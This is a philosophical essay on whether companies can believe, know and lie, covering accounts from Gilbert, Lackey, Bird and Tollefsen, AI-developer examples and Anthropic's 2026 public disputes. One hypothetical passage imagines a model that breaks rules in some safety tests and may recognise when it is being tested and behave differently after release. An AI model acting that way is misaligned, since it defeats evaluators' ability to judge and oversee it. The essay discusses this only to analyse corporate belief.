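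These directors meet Tuomela's conditions. They are the operative members, they act in their positions, and they openly accept the claim together. So, on his account, the company believes smoking is safe. Its advertisements are then false but sincere, because they state what it believes, and the company has not lied. Lackey thinks the company has obviously lied, and concludes that joint acceptance is not group belief. According to Ball's *Critical Notice*, she generalises from this case, requiring any account of group belief to be able to distinguish a group that is asserting its belief from one that is lying.

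She adds a parallel test for bullshit, using an example based on BP. Executives jointly accept that the dispersants used on an oil spill are safe because the claim protects the company's money and reputation, and none of them cares whether it is true. If joint acceptance were enough for group belief, the company would sincerely believe this claim too.

Dunn finds the argument compelling and agrees with Lackey that the problem is how voluntary joint acceptance is. If joint acceptance were enough for group belief, a board could deceive the public without lying by first passing a resolution that adopted the falsehood. But Dunn denies that the argument defeats every account on which a group can believe something its members do not. For instance, if a company's charter fixes a premise-based procedure in advance, the directors cannot choose the company's belief to suit themselves.

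Nothing in the tobacco example requires the directors to commit themselves jointly to "smoking is dangerous" before they agree to deny it. Each director has read the evidence, and they can go straight to agreeing what the advertisements should say. A defender might say they must have made the earlier commitment, in which case the denial would correctly count as a lie on the joint commitment account. That defence isn't available for the BP executives, who have no earlier view to commit to.

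Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that the tobacco company does not lie, and argues that we blame it because it made a blameworthy mistake in forming its beliefs. On one reading of the case, the company has the scientific evidence but fails to adjust its belief to fit. On another, the directors also jointly accept that the studies are unreliable or don't exist. The company's belief then fits its evidence, but it lacks evidence that we are entitled to expect a tobacco company to have.

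This describes something the company did wrong, but not what its customers would complain about. A company that carelessly ignored the research and sincerely advertised its cigarettes as safe would make the same kind of mistake. But the tobacco directors knew that the advertisements were false and wanted people to believe them. If calling the company a liar is meant to mark that difference, Schwengerer's answer doesn't account for it.

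### Accepting without believing

Other philosophers agree with Gilbert that groups make joint commitments, but deny that these are beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, K. Brad Wray distinguishes belief from acceptance largely as Cohen does, and adds that acceptance often serves a goal and that one cannot believe what one does not accept. Wray argues that all of Gilbert's examples are cases of acceptance. Raul Hakli reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that a group can adopt a view because it has decided to, while nobody can simply decide to believe something.

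An example of Lackey's, described by Pettigrew, supports them, though she uses it for a different purpose. Most of a group think that the horse Cisco will win a race and Whiskey very probably won't, while a minority think the reverse. Both camps rank Jasper second. Somebody asks for the group's opinion just before the race starts, so everyone agrees on Jasper. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the minority to choose Cisco. Lackey thinks a belief should not depend on how much time the group has. Pettigrew replies that people's beliefs do depend on time, since hurried judgements often differ from considered ones. That is true, but a hurried person at least thinks their answer is right, whereas nobody in the group thinks that Jasper will win.

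If Wray and Hakli are right, the tobacco company accepted that smoking is safe but did not believe it, so its directors' resolution did not make its advertisements sincere. But Lackey also needs the company to have believed that the advertisements were false, and on this view, as on Cohen's, perhaps only the directors had beliefs.

Gilbert and Pilchman reply that joint commitments are not acceptances either. Six strangers are sitting in a train compartment when one says it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. Gilbert holds that the six now collectively believe this, and that they became a group only by agreeing. Acceptance has to be willed by whoever accepts, and before they agreed there was no group to will anything. Even in an established group, murmuring agreement that a meeting has gone on long enough is hardly an act of the group's will.

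They also reply with the example of a couple, Fran and Trudy, who decide that they need to believe their future is bright. This decision doesn't yet give them the collective belief, because one of them still has to say that the future is bright and the other has to agree, and either might lose interest before then. Hakli answers that this last step requires nothing special, so the couple can still form the view whenever they want to.

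Hakli seems right about this, at least for companies. The train example shows that some collective views arise without a decision, but a board that votes to adopt "the risk is low" has clearly decided on it. Tollefsen suggests that the inability to believe at will may be a limitation of human psychology that groups do not share. If so, we still need to explain why a state that a group can freely choose counts as a belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces part of the difficulty to Gilbert's wording, since a commitment to "doing something as a body" sounds like a commitment to act.

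Gilbert and Pilchman think that both sides of this dispute repeat Cohen's error of borrowing the idea of belief from individuals. They propose treating group belief as a distinct kind of belief, with features that researchers should study separately. This is possible, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to accuse a company of lying or defend it against that charge. Lying involves belief because a liar regards the statement as false. If a group can "believe" something without anybody regarding it as true, we cannot assume that such a belief makes a statement honest.

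### Adding a link to truth

A defender of joint commitment can respond to the tobacco example by adding a condition that ties the commitment to truth. The most direct condition is that every operative member must believe the claim, but that brings back the requirement of shared private belief, which Gilbert set out to avoid.

A subtler version applies the condition to the procedure. A group believes a claim if and only if its operative members have a joint commitment to believe it as a body, and each of them believes that the procedure they used to form the commitment is reliable (likely to produce true results). They need not have thought about its reliability, as long as they would say it is reliable if asked and have no reason to doubt it. They must trust the procedure on this occasion, including the quality of the opinions that go into it. For example, a committee may trust majority votes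 in general but not one taken after its members had been drinking.

The tobacco directors fail this condition because they know that choosing a position for its effect on sales is no way to find out whether it is true. So do the BP executives. Groups that fool themselves can still have beliefs, since their members only have to think their procedure is reliable. The condition also makes group belief less voluntary, because people cannot decide to find a procedure trustworthy. A board may still choose a procedure whose result it can foresee, but individuals have similar control over their own beliefs, as when someone reads a book expecting it to persuade them.

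A harder case is a tobacco board that decides to defer to a respected academic who doubts the link between smoking and heart disease. If the directors think their own evidence is better than the academic's opinion, they do not regard deferring as reliable here, and the company does not believe the link is doubtful. If they come to think the academic knows something they do not, the company does believe it, however bad their original motives were. Both verdicts seem right.

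On the amended account, the tobacco company does not believe its advertisements. This doesn't show that the company lied, because the directors never jointly committed themselves to "smoking is dangerous", and without that commitment the company does not believe that the advertisements are false. The BP executives' company is in the same position, having also asserted something that it does not believe. The account therefore separates sincere statements from insincere ones but cannot tell a lie from bullshit. Telling them apart requires looking at what the directors privately thought. The alternative is to define lying more loosely, as asserting what one does not believe.

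The amended account also makes it harder for a group to believe something that its members reject, because members who trust the procedure have a reason to adopt its result. They can reject that result only if they think a good procedure went wrong this time, or if they are psychologically unable to believe it. Widespread private dissent is therefore evidence that the members don't trust the procedure, and if they don't trust it, the group has no belief.

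### The Group Agent Account

Lackey's alternative has two clauses. A group believes a claim if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe the claim, and
2. putting together the grounds on which those members believe it does not produce a substantively incoherent set.

The first clause gives the right result in the tobacco example. The same studies convinced the directors that smoking is dangerous, so the company believes it too, and its advertisements contradict that belief. The board cannot change this by passing a resolution, because a vote does not change what the directors believe.

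Lackey gives no figure for a "significant percentage". Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, mentions Lackey's example of a department that believes something despite one sceptical member, so the share can be below 100%. It should be above 50%. If 30% were enough, a group of ten could believe both a claim, because three members accept it, and its opposite, because the other seven accept that. Even a majority rule allows the discursive dilemma, because the second clause applies to the reasons for one belief at a time. Ana, Ben and Carla's company would believe that each condition for a safe release holds and also that the release is unsafe.

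Lackey takes the idea of operative members from Tuomela, who holds that an organisation's rules determine which members are operative. This brings the organisation's structure into an account that was supposed to start from individuals. Ball imagines a company whose chief executive believes a claim that a junior employee rejects, and a second version in which the two have swapped jobs but everyone's beliefs are the same. The company may believe the claim in the first version and not in the second. Ball also points out that if influence over the company's actions is what matters, members may be operative to different degrees. A chief scientist's doubts might then count for more than a new reviewer's, and a simple percentage of members would be the wrong measure.

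Some corporate knowledge does not seem to belong to any operative member. Nagel searched for a restaurant with Google's browser and followed Google's map there and back. Nagel concludes that Google knows where the dinner took place, though probably no employee ever saw the data. One could count the algorithms as operative members, as Nagel suggests, but then the question becomes what the algorithms believe, not what the company believes.

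The company can also choose who its operative members are. Nagel imagines the tobacco company enlarging its board with cheerful smokers who know nothing of the research, until the informed directors are a small minority. Similarly, if three of an AI developer's ten reviewers think that the risk is low, adding five who already agree with them would create a majority of eight out of fifteen. Nagel allows that the tobacco company might then really believe its advertisements, and so might not be lying, but thinks that it would be no less responsible for them. Lackey uses our judgements about corporate responsibility as a guide to what companies believe, but they are a poor guide if a company can change its belief completely and remain just as responsible.

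### When believers have conflicting reasons

The second clause is meant to exclude what Lackey calls base fragility. Dunn illustrates it with a department whose members all think that a certain candidate is the best person to hire. Half of them want the department to thrive and think the candidate is the best researcher and teacher. The other half secretly want to destroy it and think the candidate is the worst. It is unclear whether strong evidence that the candidate is an excellent researcher would support the department's belief or undermine it. The members also could not use the belief to plan together, since they want the candidate for opposite purposes. Lackey concludes that the members have individual beliefs but the department has none.

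Pettigrew tests this with the case of a tobacco board whose eleven members have all read the same research. Six correctly remember that tobacco contains chemical A, which causes cancer, and does not contain chemical B. The other five misremember, and think it contains B, which they believe causes cancer, and does not contain A. All eleven believe that smoking causes cancer, but the board announces that it does not. Pettigrew thinks the board is surely lying, but under the second clause the board does not believe that smoking causes cancer, so its announcement does not contradict what it believes.

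Lackey could answer that the six rely only on the presence and effects of A and the five on those of B, that tobacco might contain both, and that the two sides contradict each other only in what they think about the other's chemical. This answer would rescue the verdict in Pettigrew's example, but the charge of lying would then depend on which of a director's thoughts count as grounds and which are only background. The answer also fails when the two sides' main reasons contradict each other.

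Nagel objects that a group can still hold a belief when its members' reasons for it conflict, although the conflict makes the belief irrational. An anti-vaccination group might agree that a vaccine does not prevent serious illness, although half of its members think the vaccine is salt water and the other half think the illness is trivial. The shared claim still explains what the group does and whom it expels. Individuals also hold beliefs for conflicting reasons that they keep apart in their minds, and we don't conclude that they lack those beliefs.

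Dunn argues that the second clause excludes too little for Lackey's own purposes. Suppose half of a panel of security advisers think a country is stable because its economy is sound, and the other half because its politics are sound. These grounds are compatible, so the panel believes the country is stable. If the economy then collapses, it is as unclear as before what happens to the panel's belief, and the advisers would make different contingency plans. Tightening the clause to exclude the panel would leave few groups with any beliefs. It makes more sense to treat coherent grounds as a mark of a well-founded group belief, and to count badly founded group beliefs as beliefs too.

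### Beliefs that nobody voices

Lackey's first clause counts what operative members think even if they have never told anybody, so Gilbert's silent philosophy department is a problem again. Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where the members of a group each privately hold one view, wrongly think the others hold the opposite, and so speak and act as if they held the opposite view too.

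Suppose the directors of a tobacco company tell one another that the evidence against smoking is strong, and agree to deny it in public to protect the company. They explain the plan to senior managers and take care that nobody leaks it. But each director privately dismisses the science and thinks smoking is safe, without the others knowing. On the Group Agent Account, the company believes smoking is safe, so its denials are sincere. Yet everything it does, including the briefing and the secrecy, makes sense only if it is hiding something it takes to be true. Lackey herself requires that a group's belief be able to play a part in the group's deliberations, and a belief that every director conceals cannot do so.

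She could reply that the company is mistaken about its own beliefs, as people sometimes are. But then the directors' discussion of what the company believes, and what to do about it, would be about a belief the company does not have. The account also gives a strange result for juries. Suppose all the jurors privately think a defendant guilty out of racial prejudice, which they are ashamed to admit. They examine the admissible evidence scrupulously, find it points overwhelmingly to innocence, and acquit. The Group Agent Account implies that this jury believes the defendant is guilty.

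Counting only the beliefs that members express would deal with these examples, but a company would then believe that its product is safe if its executives each said so without caring whether it was true. Counting only sincere expressions avoids this, but leaves out beliefs that members take for granted and never express. For example, a team of engineers believes that two and two make four, even if none of them has ever said so to the others.

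Ignoring silent beliefs altogether would be dangerous in a safety review, because a company would benefit if its staff were afraid to speak. But a company in which seven reviewers told the directors about their doubts is in a different position from one in which they told nobody, yet the Group Agent Account gives the same answer for both.

### The ten signatories under each account

Three of the ten signatories think the risk is low and seven think it is not, but all ten signed, and the board adopted "the risk is low". The table treats the signatories as the members whose opinions count, and assumes that the seven kept their doubts to themselves.

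| Account | Does the company believe that the risk is low? | Does it believe that the risk is not low? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | No, only three of ten do | Yes, seven of ten do |
| Complex summative | No | No, because the doubts are not common knowledge |
| Shokri's | No | Only if most members also think that most of the group doubts it |
| Joint commitment or joint acceptance | Yes, through the signatures and the resolution | No |
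| Wray's and Hakli's | No, it only accepts this | No |
| Amended joint commitment | No, if the seven distrust the process | No |
| Group Agent Account | No | Yes, if the seven doubters' reasons fit together |

The letter to the regulator can be the company's own lie only if the company believes that the risk is not low. On the facts given, the simple summative account and the Group Agent Account allow us to conclude that it does. The complex summative account would too if the doubts were common knowledge.

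On the amended joint commitment account, whether the company believes that the risk is low depends on what the seven think of the process. Someone who signed a statement while thinking it false has good reason to think that counting signatures is unreliable, and if the seven do think so, the company has no belief about the risk. If they instead understood their signatures as certifying that the company had followed a sound procedure, and trusted that procedure, the company might believe that the risk is low. If only the directors are operative members, the company believes it as long as the directors trusted the signatures.

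Other verdicts change if nine sincere directors count as operative members along with the signatories, because most operative members then believe the letter. The letter is sincere on the simple summative account, and also on the Group Agent Account if the believers have compatible reasons.

Under the Group Agent Account, what the company believes also depends on why the seven doubt that the risk is low. Suppose the model behaved well in most of its safety tests and broke the rules in a few. In one version, all seven think the model cannot tell a test from real use, so the few failures show what it will do after release. Because their reasons fit together, the company believes the risk is not low. If it sent the letter to deceive the regulator, it lied.

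In another version, only three of the seven reason like this. The other four think the model can tell when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is no evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. All seven still think the risk is not low, but three of them rely on the claim that the model cannot recognise tests and four on the claim that it can. The second clause fails, so the company does not believe that the risk is not low. It does not believe that the risk is low either, since only the remaining three of the ten members think so. The company therefore has no belief that the letter contradicts, so it has not lied.

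One could avoid this result by counting the four who agree with one another as a significant share, but a threshold of 40% would let a group that split five to five believe both sides of a question. It is more plausible that the account is wrong. The same seven people signed the same sentence, thinking it false, and the regulator received the same letter. Their conflicting reasons do affect what the company should do next, because the four would want better tests, while the three would accept the existing failures as real and want to fix the model. But all seven have a reason to tell the regulator that the risk is not low.

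Pettigrew suggests matching the account of group belief to the remedy rather than using one account for every purpose. A fine reduces shareholders' wealth, and they then put pressure on the board, so it suits a company that denied something most of its directors believed. An order to change internal rules suits a company whose procedures produced the belief.

All the accounts in the table require somebody in the company to hold or accept the view now. Ball describes an organisation that follows a written policy when a rare situation arises. The policy's author has left, and no current member had an opinion on the matter before looking it up. Ball thinks there is a case for saying the organisation already had a belief about what to do, because the policy was there to guide its actions.

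## Reading a company's beliefs from what it does

A written policy can guide a company long after everyone who wrote it has left. Some philosophers therefore look for a company's beliefs in its rules, records and conduct, and only indirectly in what its current staff think. Their accounts also explain how a company can have intentions, which matters when it is accused of lying, because lying usually involves intent to deceive.

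### Decisions that count as the company's

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations act on their own intentions because they have a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's.

French imagined three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. They read reports from the company's lawyers, accountants and planners, which colleagues have reviewed and revised, diluting any writer's private motives. The executives then vote, and their vote is also Gulf Oil's decision because the company's rules authorise them to decide this way. If joining fits the company's established policy, French would say that the company joined for its own reasons. If one executive voted yes to please a superior, that motive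 would explain only that executive's vote.

On this account, an AI developer that adopts a rule against releasing models that fail a security test intends to keep such models from the public, whatever the directors' motives were. But people often make decisions outside the official structure. A founder may settle a release date by phone, and the committee may then vote for it as a formality. French could count the founder's informal influence as part of the structure. That would be more realistic but would blur the line between the company's decisions and the founder's.

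### Representing, aiming and acting

Functionalists define a mental state by what produces it and what it brings about, so a belief need not pass through official channels. Tollefsen (2025) explains in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* that organisations, like brains, might therefore have mental states. List and Pettit require a group agent to represent how things are, have aims and act on both, and these requirements are functional in the same sense.

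Suppose a developer keeps a database that rates each of its models from 1 to 4 for risk. Test results change the ratings, and the company's access system lets customers use only models rated 1 or 2. If a model rated 2 fails a test, its rating goes up and customers lose access. The rating works much like a belief, even if nobody looks at it that day.

A thermostat also responds to its surroundings and acts to reach a target, but few people think it has beliefs. A company differs in degree because it connects its ratings to many other claims and has to keep them consistent over time, as List and Pettit argue.

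Tollefsen prefers interpretivism, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer takes what Dennett called the intentional stance by treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. According to Tollefsen, if this gives a consistent and useful understanding of an organisation's behaviour, the organisation really has those beliefs and aims. She holds that they are dispositions of the whole organisation and that there is no further hidden state to look for. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, she adds that an organisation has a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and takes responsibility.

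In an example from Tollefsen's earlier work, one can predict that Ford will discount its largest vehicles if petrol prices rise, because it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy them. Critics reply that the prediction is really about Ford's executives, and that anyone who knows what they believe and want gains nothing by attributing the same beliefs to Ford. Tollefsen could answer that people make such predictions without knowing who the executives are, and that the predictions still hold after the board changes. But the predictions may work only because anyone who gets the job will want to avoid losses.

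Conduct often fails to distinguish belief from acceptance, which is a more serious problem for interpreting official statements. Ford would offer the same discounts if its managers had merely assumed falling demand for planning purposes. Similarly, a board that treats "the risk is low" as a working assumption may approve the same release as a board that believes it. Looking at the company's conduct in several settings helps, because acceptance can be limited to one purpose. If the company relies on "low" when writing to the regulator but assumes a higher risk when it buys insurance, plans for emergencies and decides who may use the model, it probably does not believe the risk is low.

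Tollefsen now also argues that attributing beliefs to an institution can change it. When someone tells a friend that they intend to go to the gym, the friend expects to see them there and asks for an explanation if they don't come. Companies create similar expectations. In 1999 the tobacco company Philip Morris stopped fighting over whether tobacco was safe and began presenting itself, to its employees as well as the public, as a responsible company. Attributions made by outsiders can also change a company. Tollefsen notes that after a court held a bank to have knowledge spread among several employees, most banks began using software to track deposits. If an attribution changes an organisation in this way, it may be more accurate afterwards than when it was first made.

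### Knowledge spread across a division of labour

The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further than most in separating what an organisation knows from what its members think. A standard example is the USS Palau, a US Navy ship that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied. Each member of its radar team has only some of the information needed to locate the ship, but the ship still navigates successfully. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, therefore think the crew as a whole can know where it is.

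Bird sets three conditions for a group to have this sort of knowledge:

1. The group characteristically produces claims, such as reports or published papers.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make those claims more likely to be true.
3. The claims feed into its actions or its further inquiries.

Bird's main example is the scientific community, which publishes papers, checks them by peer review and builds on them. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, retell Bird's story of Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a neglected field. Some years later, Dr N. has died, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds the paper through an index and cites it, and it becomes well known. Bird thinks the scientific community knew the result even while nobody alive was aware of it.

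Lackey objects that such knowledge would have no connection with what the group does. In a case she adapts from Tollefsen, the 47 members of a United Nations commission each enter data into a computer, which calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to a newspaper. No member is aware of the result. If asked to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, the members would see no reason to agree, so the supposed knowledge would not affect their decision.

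Hiller and Randall reply that individuals also fail to act on what they know when a question catches them off guard. They argue that polling the members is the wrong way to use the commission's data. If the commission had decided beforehand to vote for more funding whenever the computer showed a rise, the computer's result would determine the vote, and they think it plausible that the commission would then know about the rise.

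This reply is convincing, but it makes the commission's knowledge depend on how it has arranged to use the computer's results. The same applies to a failed safety test in an AI developer's files. If the failure automatically blocks the model's release, the developer has a good claim to know about it even before any employee reads the result. The claim is much weaker if the file sits in an archive that plays no part in any decision. Bird's verdict on Dr N. therefore seems too generous, at least when applied to companies, because it implies that a company knows whatever is in its archives.

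Lackey also objects that Bird cannot properly distinguish cases where a group is responsible because it should have known something from cases where it is not responsible. In The Philosophers' Magazine she says that the Bush administration can be held responsible for wrongly invading Iraq only if it knew, or at least should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If every accessible file counted as knowledge, there would be hardly any difference between what a group knew and what it should have known. Tollefsen quotes a statement by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". The FBI held the information but had no effective way of finding it and passing it on to people who could use it.

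Simion and colleagues add that Bird makes it too easy to belong to a group that knows something. If contributing to the common goal is enough, the person who delivers a research team's post may count as a member. Employment contracts don't settle who belongs to such a group in a company either, since outside contractors may run some of its safety tests.

### Aims that nobody planned

The same accounts explain how a company can aim at something that none of its staff aims at. *The aim of belief and the aim of science* (Bird, 2019) gives the example of a firm that aims to make profits for its shareholders. Its employees may want a salary, a career or interesting work, but the firm's incentives lead them to act in ways that together make a profit. Similarly, armies exist to defend a country, though many soldiers enlist for companionship or excitement.

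Suppose an AI developer pays its engineers a bonus for launching on time. Its finance department gives the testing team a fixed quarterly budget, and a release rule says that a model may go out if the tests completed by the launch date show no serious problem. Each policy seems reasonable on its own, and the people who wrote them never met. But together the policies mean that when a model needs extra testing, the money runs out, the engineers press ahead, and the model passes because nobody has run the remaining tests. A critic may say that the company intends to launch on time even if that means less testing.

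French would look at whether launches under these rules fit the company's established policy. If they do, the company launches intentionally, but it is less clear that it intends to skip tests, because no policy mentions skipping them. Functionalists would ask whether the company adjusts its behaviour to keep its launch dates. Suppose the directors double the testing budget, and managers respond by bringing the launch dates forward, so that the number of unfinished tests stays the same. That suggests the company is pursuing early launches. If the extra money leads to more testing instead, the earlier skipped tests look like a side effect of a badly designed budget. An interpretivist would make the same comparison, because there is more reason to attribute the aim of launching early to the company if doing so helps us predict what it does after the rules change.

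Bird distinguishes an institution's constitutive aim, which makes it the kind of institution it is, from other things it regularly does. An army that stopped holding parades would still be an army, but one that did nothing towards defence would not. Knowing a company's constitutive aim therefore doesn't tell us what it intended in a particular case. A company may exist to make a profit and still sincerely intend to delay a dangerous product.

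Incentives also provide evidence about deception. If a developer promotes staff who write reassuring reports and reassigns those who write worrying ones, the directors will receive reassuring reports whatever the test results. A court might not find anyone who planned this. But if managers keep these incentives after someone points out their effect, the effect is much harder to call accidental.

### Explaining group action without a group mind

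Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, accepts that groups do things but denies that this requires group minds. When ten people push a car, they all help to bring about one event, and there is no eleventh agent. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (Ludwig 2015) classes most problem solving in organisations as complementary, meaning that people divide a complex task among themselves, their instruments and features of their surroundings. Orchestras, football teams and corporations all work like this. An orchestra can play a symphony that no member could play alone, but it doesn't contain an extra musician. Ludwig would therefore say that the crew of the Palau navigate the ship together, and that this gives us no reason to believe the crew has a mind of its own.

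Ludwig explains institutions in terms of roles. A spokesperson's letter to a regulator counts as the company's statement because other people accept that whoever holds that role may speak for it. Tollefsen also cites Ludwig for the objection that nobody can have a belief in isolation. A person who believes that a model is dangerous also has countless beliefs about computers, people and harm, and it is doubtful that a company has such a network. Defenders of group agents can reply that a large company has views on many connected subjects, though this is harder to say of a small committee.

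Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, objected to French that people are morally responsible for an act only if they form the intention and carry it out with their own bodies. A corporation acts through the bodies of its members, so the members are responsible for what it does. Velasquez also warned that blaming the corporation lets guilty employees escape and punishes innocent employees and shareholders. His objection is a good reason to look for responsible individuals, but one can blame both them and the company. It is weaker as an argument about belief, because a company's system for passing on information can fail even when every employee does their job properly.

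Fictionalists think that sentences like "the company believes the risk is low" are always false but useful as a pretence. Axeman raises the related possibility that people morally blame corporations to get them to accept legal responsibility or pay compensation. Tollefsen objects that fictionalism doesn't explain why the pretence is useful to the historians, economists and lawyers who rely on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that false theories sometimes explain things well, but that explanatory power is still some evidence that a claim isn't simply false.

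A fictionalist can answer that the pretence is useful because it summarises complicated facts about individuals. This is convincing where someone could, in principle, list those facts. In 1994 the researcher Stanton Glantz received several thousand pages of documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and he and his colleagues concluded that the company had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive. A list of who wrote and read each document could replace that conclusion, although few employees would appear on it for the whole period. The list would be more informative, but it would leave out the fact that the company's later decisions drew on what earlier employees had found.

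More would be lost if organisations could not know anything. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, so denying that groups have beliefs seems to require denying that they have knowledge. Product labels that refer to chemicals "known to the State of California" to cause cancer would then be false, and so would a regulator's finding that a company knew of a defect. Replacing "knew" with "accepted" doesn't help much because, as Simion and colleagues point out, a government can know that its budget will run out before the end of the year although its members have never agreed that it will. They recommend starting from group knowledge and staying neutral on whether groups have beliefs in the strict sense. On this approach, a company may have known that a model was dangerous when it told a regulator otherwise, even if philosophers never agree on whether it believed anything.

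### What is Anthropic?

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner and critic of AI companies, publicly asked what Anthropic really is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Both men tried to show what the company is committed to by listing what it had done. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Calvin's criticisms and reprinted Amodei's reply in the newsletter thezvi.

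Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also pointed to a new version of the company's safety policy, which dropped some earlier commitments, and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with measures that he said had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic had supported a California AI safety law when this was politically risky, refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and set its biology filters so strictly that they also blocked legitimate work. It had also delayed the general release of its powerful Mythos-class models, which it had had since February, until June while it improved its safeguards against cyberattacks.

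Amodei regarded the chips, the compute and the research spending as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed the company could have handled some other things better, including the draft bill. He explained that the two lists fit together because Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it shows rivals that they can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

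That explanation is coherent, but it makes the spending nearly useless as evidence, because a company that cared only about market leadership would also buy the compute. The table gives two possible readings of some of the same conduct.

| Conduct | If safety comes first | If commercial advantage comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Compute deals | Anthropic must lead in order to influence rivals | Leading is profitable |
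| Delay of Mythos-class models | It wanted defenders to be ready | It feared blame for attacks |
| Strict biology filters | It wanted to prevent weapons | It wanted to avoid a scandal |
| Draft bill | It wanted a law that Congress might pass | It wanted to limit the government's power over it |

A choice that involves a sacrifice is evidence of a company's priorities only to the extent that a company with different priorities would have been less likely to make it. Suppose an observer initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be safety-first or commerce-first. If a safety-first company would delay the models 80% of the time and a commerce-first company 40% of the time, the delay raises the probability that Anthropic is safety-first to 67%. The compute deals don't change this if both kinds of company would sign them. If a safety-first company would circulate such a bill 20% of the time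 and a commerce-first company 60% of the time, the probability falls to 40%. But an observer who thinks both would be equally likely to circulate it stays at 67%. The two observers reach different conclusions because they disagree about how companies with given priorities would behave, even though they agree about what Anthropic did.

Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz inferred from the bill that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the bill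 weaker than an existing proposal in important ways, but noted that someone who took safety seriously might also limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a third explanation, which Mowshowitz also reprinted. Cimino said that the damage threshold came from existing California law, that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the section on state law to better match its intentions. If so, the draft was imperfect evidence of those intentions. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so the draft at least shows what compromise Anthropic would accept.

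Anthropic might also have no single set of priorities. Daniel Little's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) contrasts the unity of a person's actions with the disunity of an organisation's. In *Organizations as Actors* (2020), Little says we should expect people in an organisation to have conflicting interests and priorities, and some not to do what their superiors want. The staff who design biology filters may have different priorities from the staff who negotiate with Congress, and both may act in the company's name. Mowshowitz doubted that any of Amodei's examples were schemes, but thought legitimate considerations other than safety had compelled the company to act as it did in several cases.

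Amodei wrote on 30 November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is evidence that the company will accept some delay for the sake of safety. The promise to stop is harder to test, because a company that continues may still believe it can build AI safely or may simply be unwilling to stop. It would be easier to test if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

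### The ten signatories and the locked-down model

The invented company's restrictions on its model are evidence that it didn't believe its letter calling the risk low, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the restrictions cost and why the company imposed them. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, and the restrictions cost $50 million and halve the chance of one. The restrictions are then worth their cost if the chance of an accident without them is above 0.1%. A company that put the chance at 0.5% might sincerely call it low and still restrict the model.

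If the company locks down every unreleased model, the restrictions are almost no evidence of what it thinks of this one. But if its policy reserves them for models it rates as high-risk, then somebody has treated this model as high-risk and the company has acted on that rating. On the functional account, "high" is then a better candidate for the company's belief than the sentence in the letter, provided that the rating also guides other decisions, such as its emergency plans.

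French's account is less decisive. The board's resolution and the restrictions could both be corporate decisions, if the right people made each of them under the company's rules. The company would then have committed itself both to treating the risk as high and to calling it low, and its decision structure alone wouldn't show whether it believed the risk was high or low.

On Bird's account, the sign-off process is a poor source of knowledge, because seven of the ten signatories thought the claim they signed was false. If those seven also reported their doubts to the security team, and the team imposed the restrictions in response, the company had a working way of acting on those doubts. Assuming the doubts were correct and well founded, the company probably knew that the risk was not low. If the seven told nobody, and the security team was just following its usual practice, the restrictions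 give us no reason to think the company knew this.

An interpretivist would compare two explanations of everything the company does. One is that it believes the risk is low and is careful anyway. The other is that it believes the risk is high and wants the regulator to think otherwise. The first fits better if the company described the restrictions in its letter and relaxed them as good test results came in. The second fits better if it concealed the restrictions, kept tightening them, and told its own insurer that the model was dangerous.

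## Which statements count as the organisation's own

A company's beliefs bear on its honesty only when the company itself has stated something. In February 2026, while Anthropic and the US Department of War were arguing over military uses of its AI, an unnamed Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was continuing "to engage in good faith". Readers naturally take this as Anthropic's statement, without asking what the spokesperson privately thinks. If the same person had said it to a neighbour, it would not have been a statement by Anthropic. Philosophers explain the difference with theories of group assertion.

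### Speaking together and speaking through someone

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, describes coordinated assertion as one of two ways a group can assert something. All the members combine their individual acts, reasonably intending to convey a claim together. Lackey's example is a stranded tour group whose members spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. A research team that composes a sentence together also makes a coordinated assertion, but if each member writes a different part of an article, Lackey counts the result as a collection of individual assertions.

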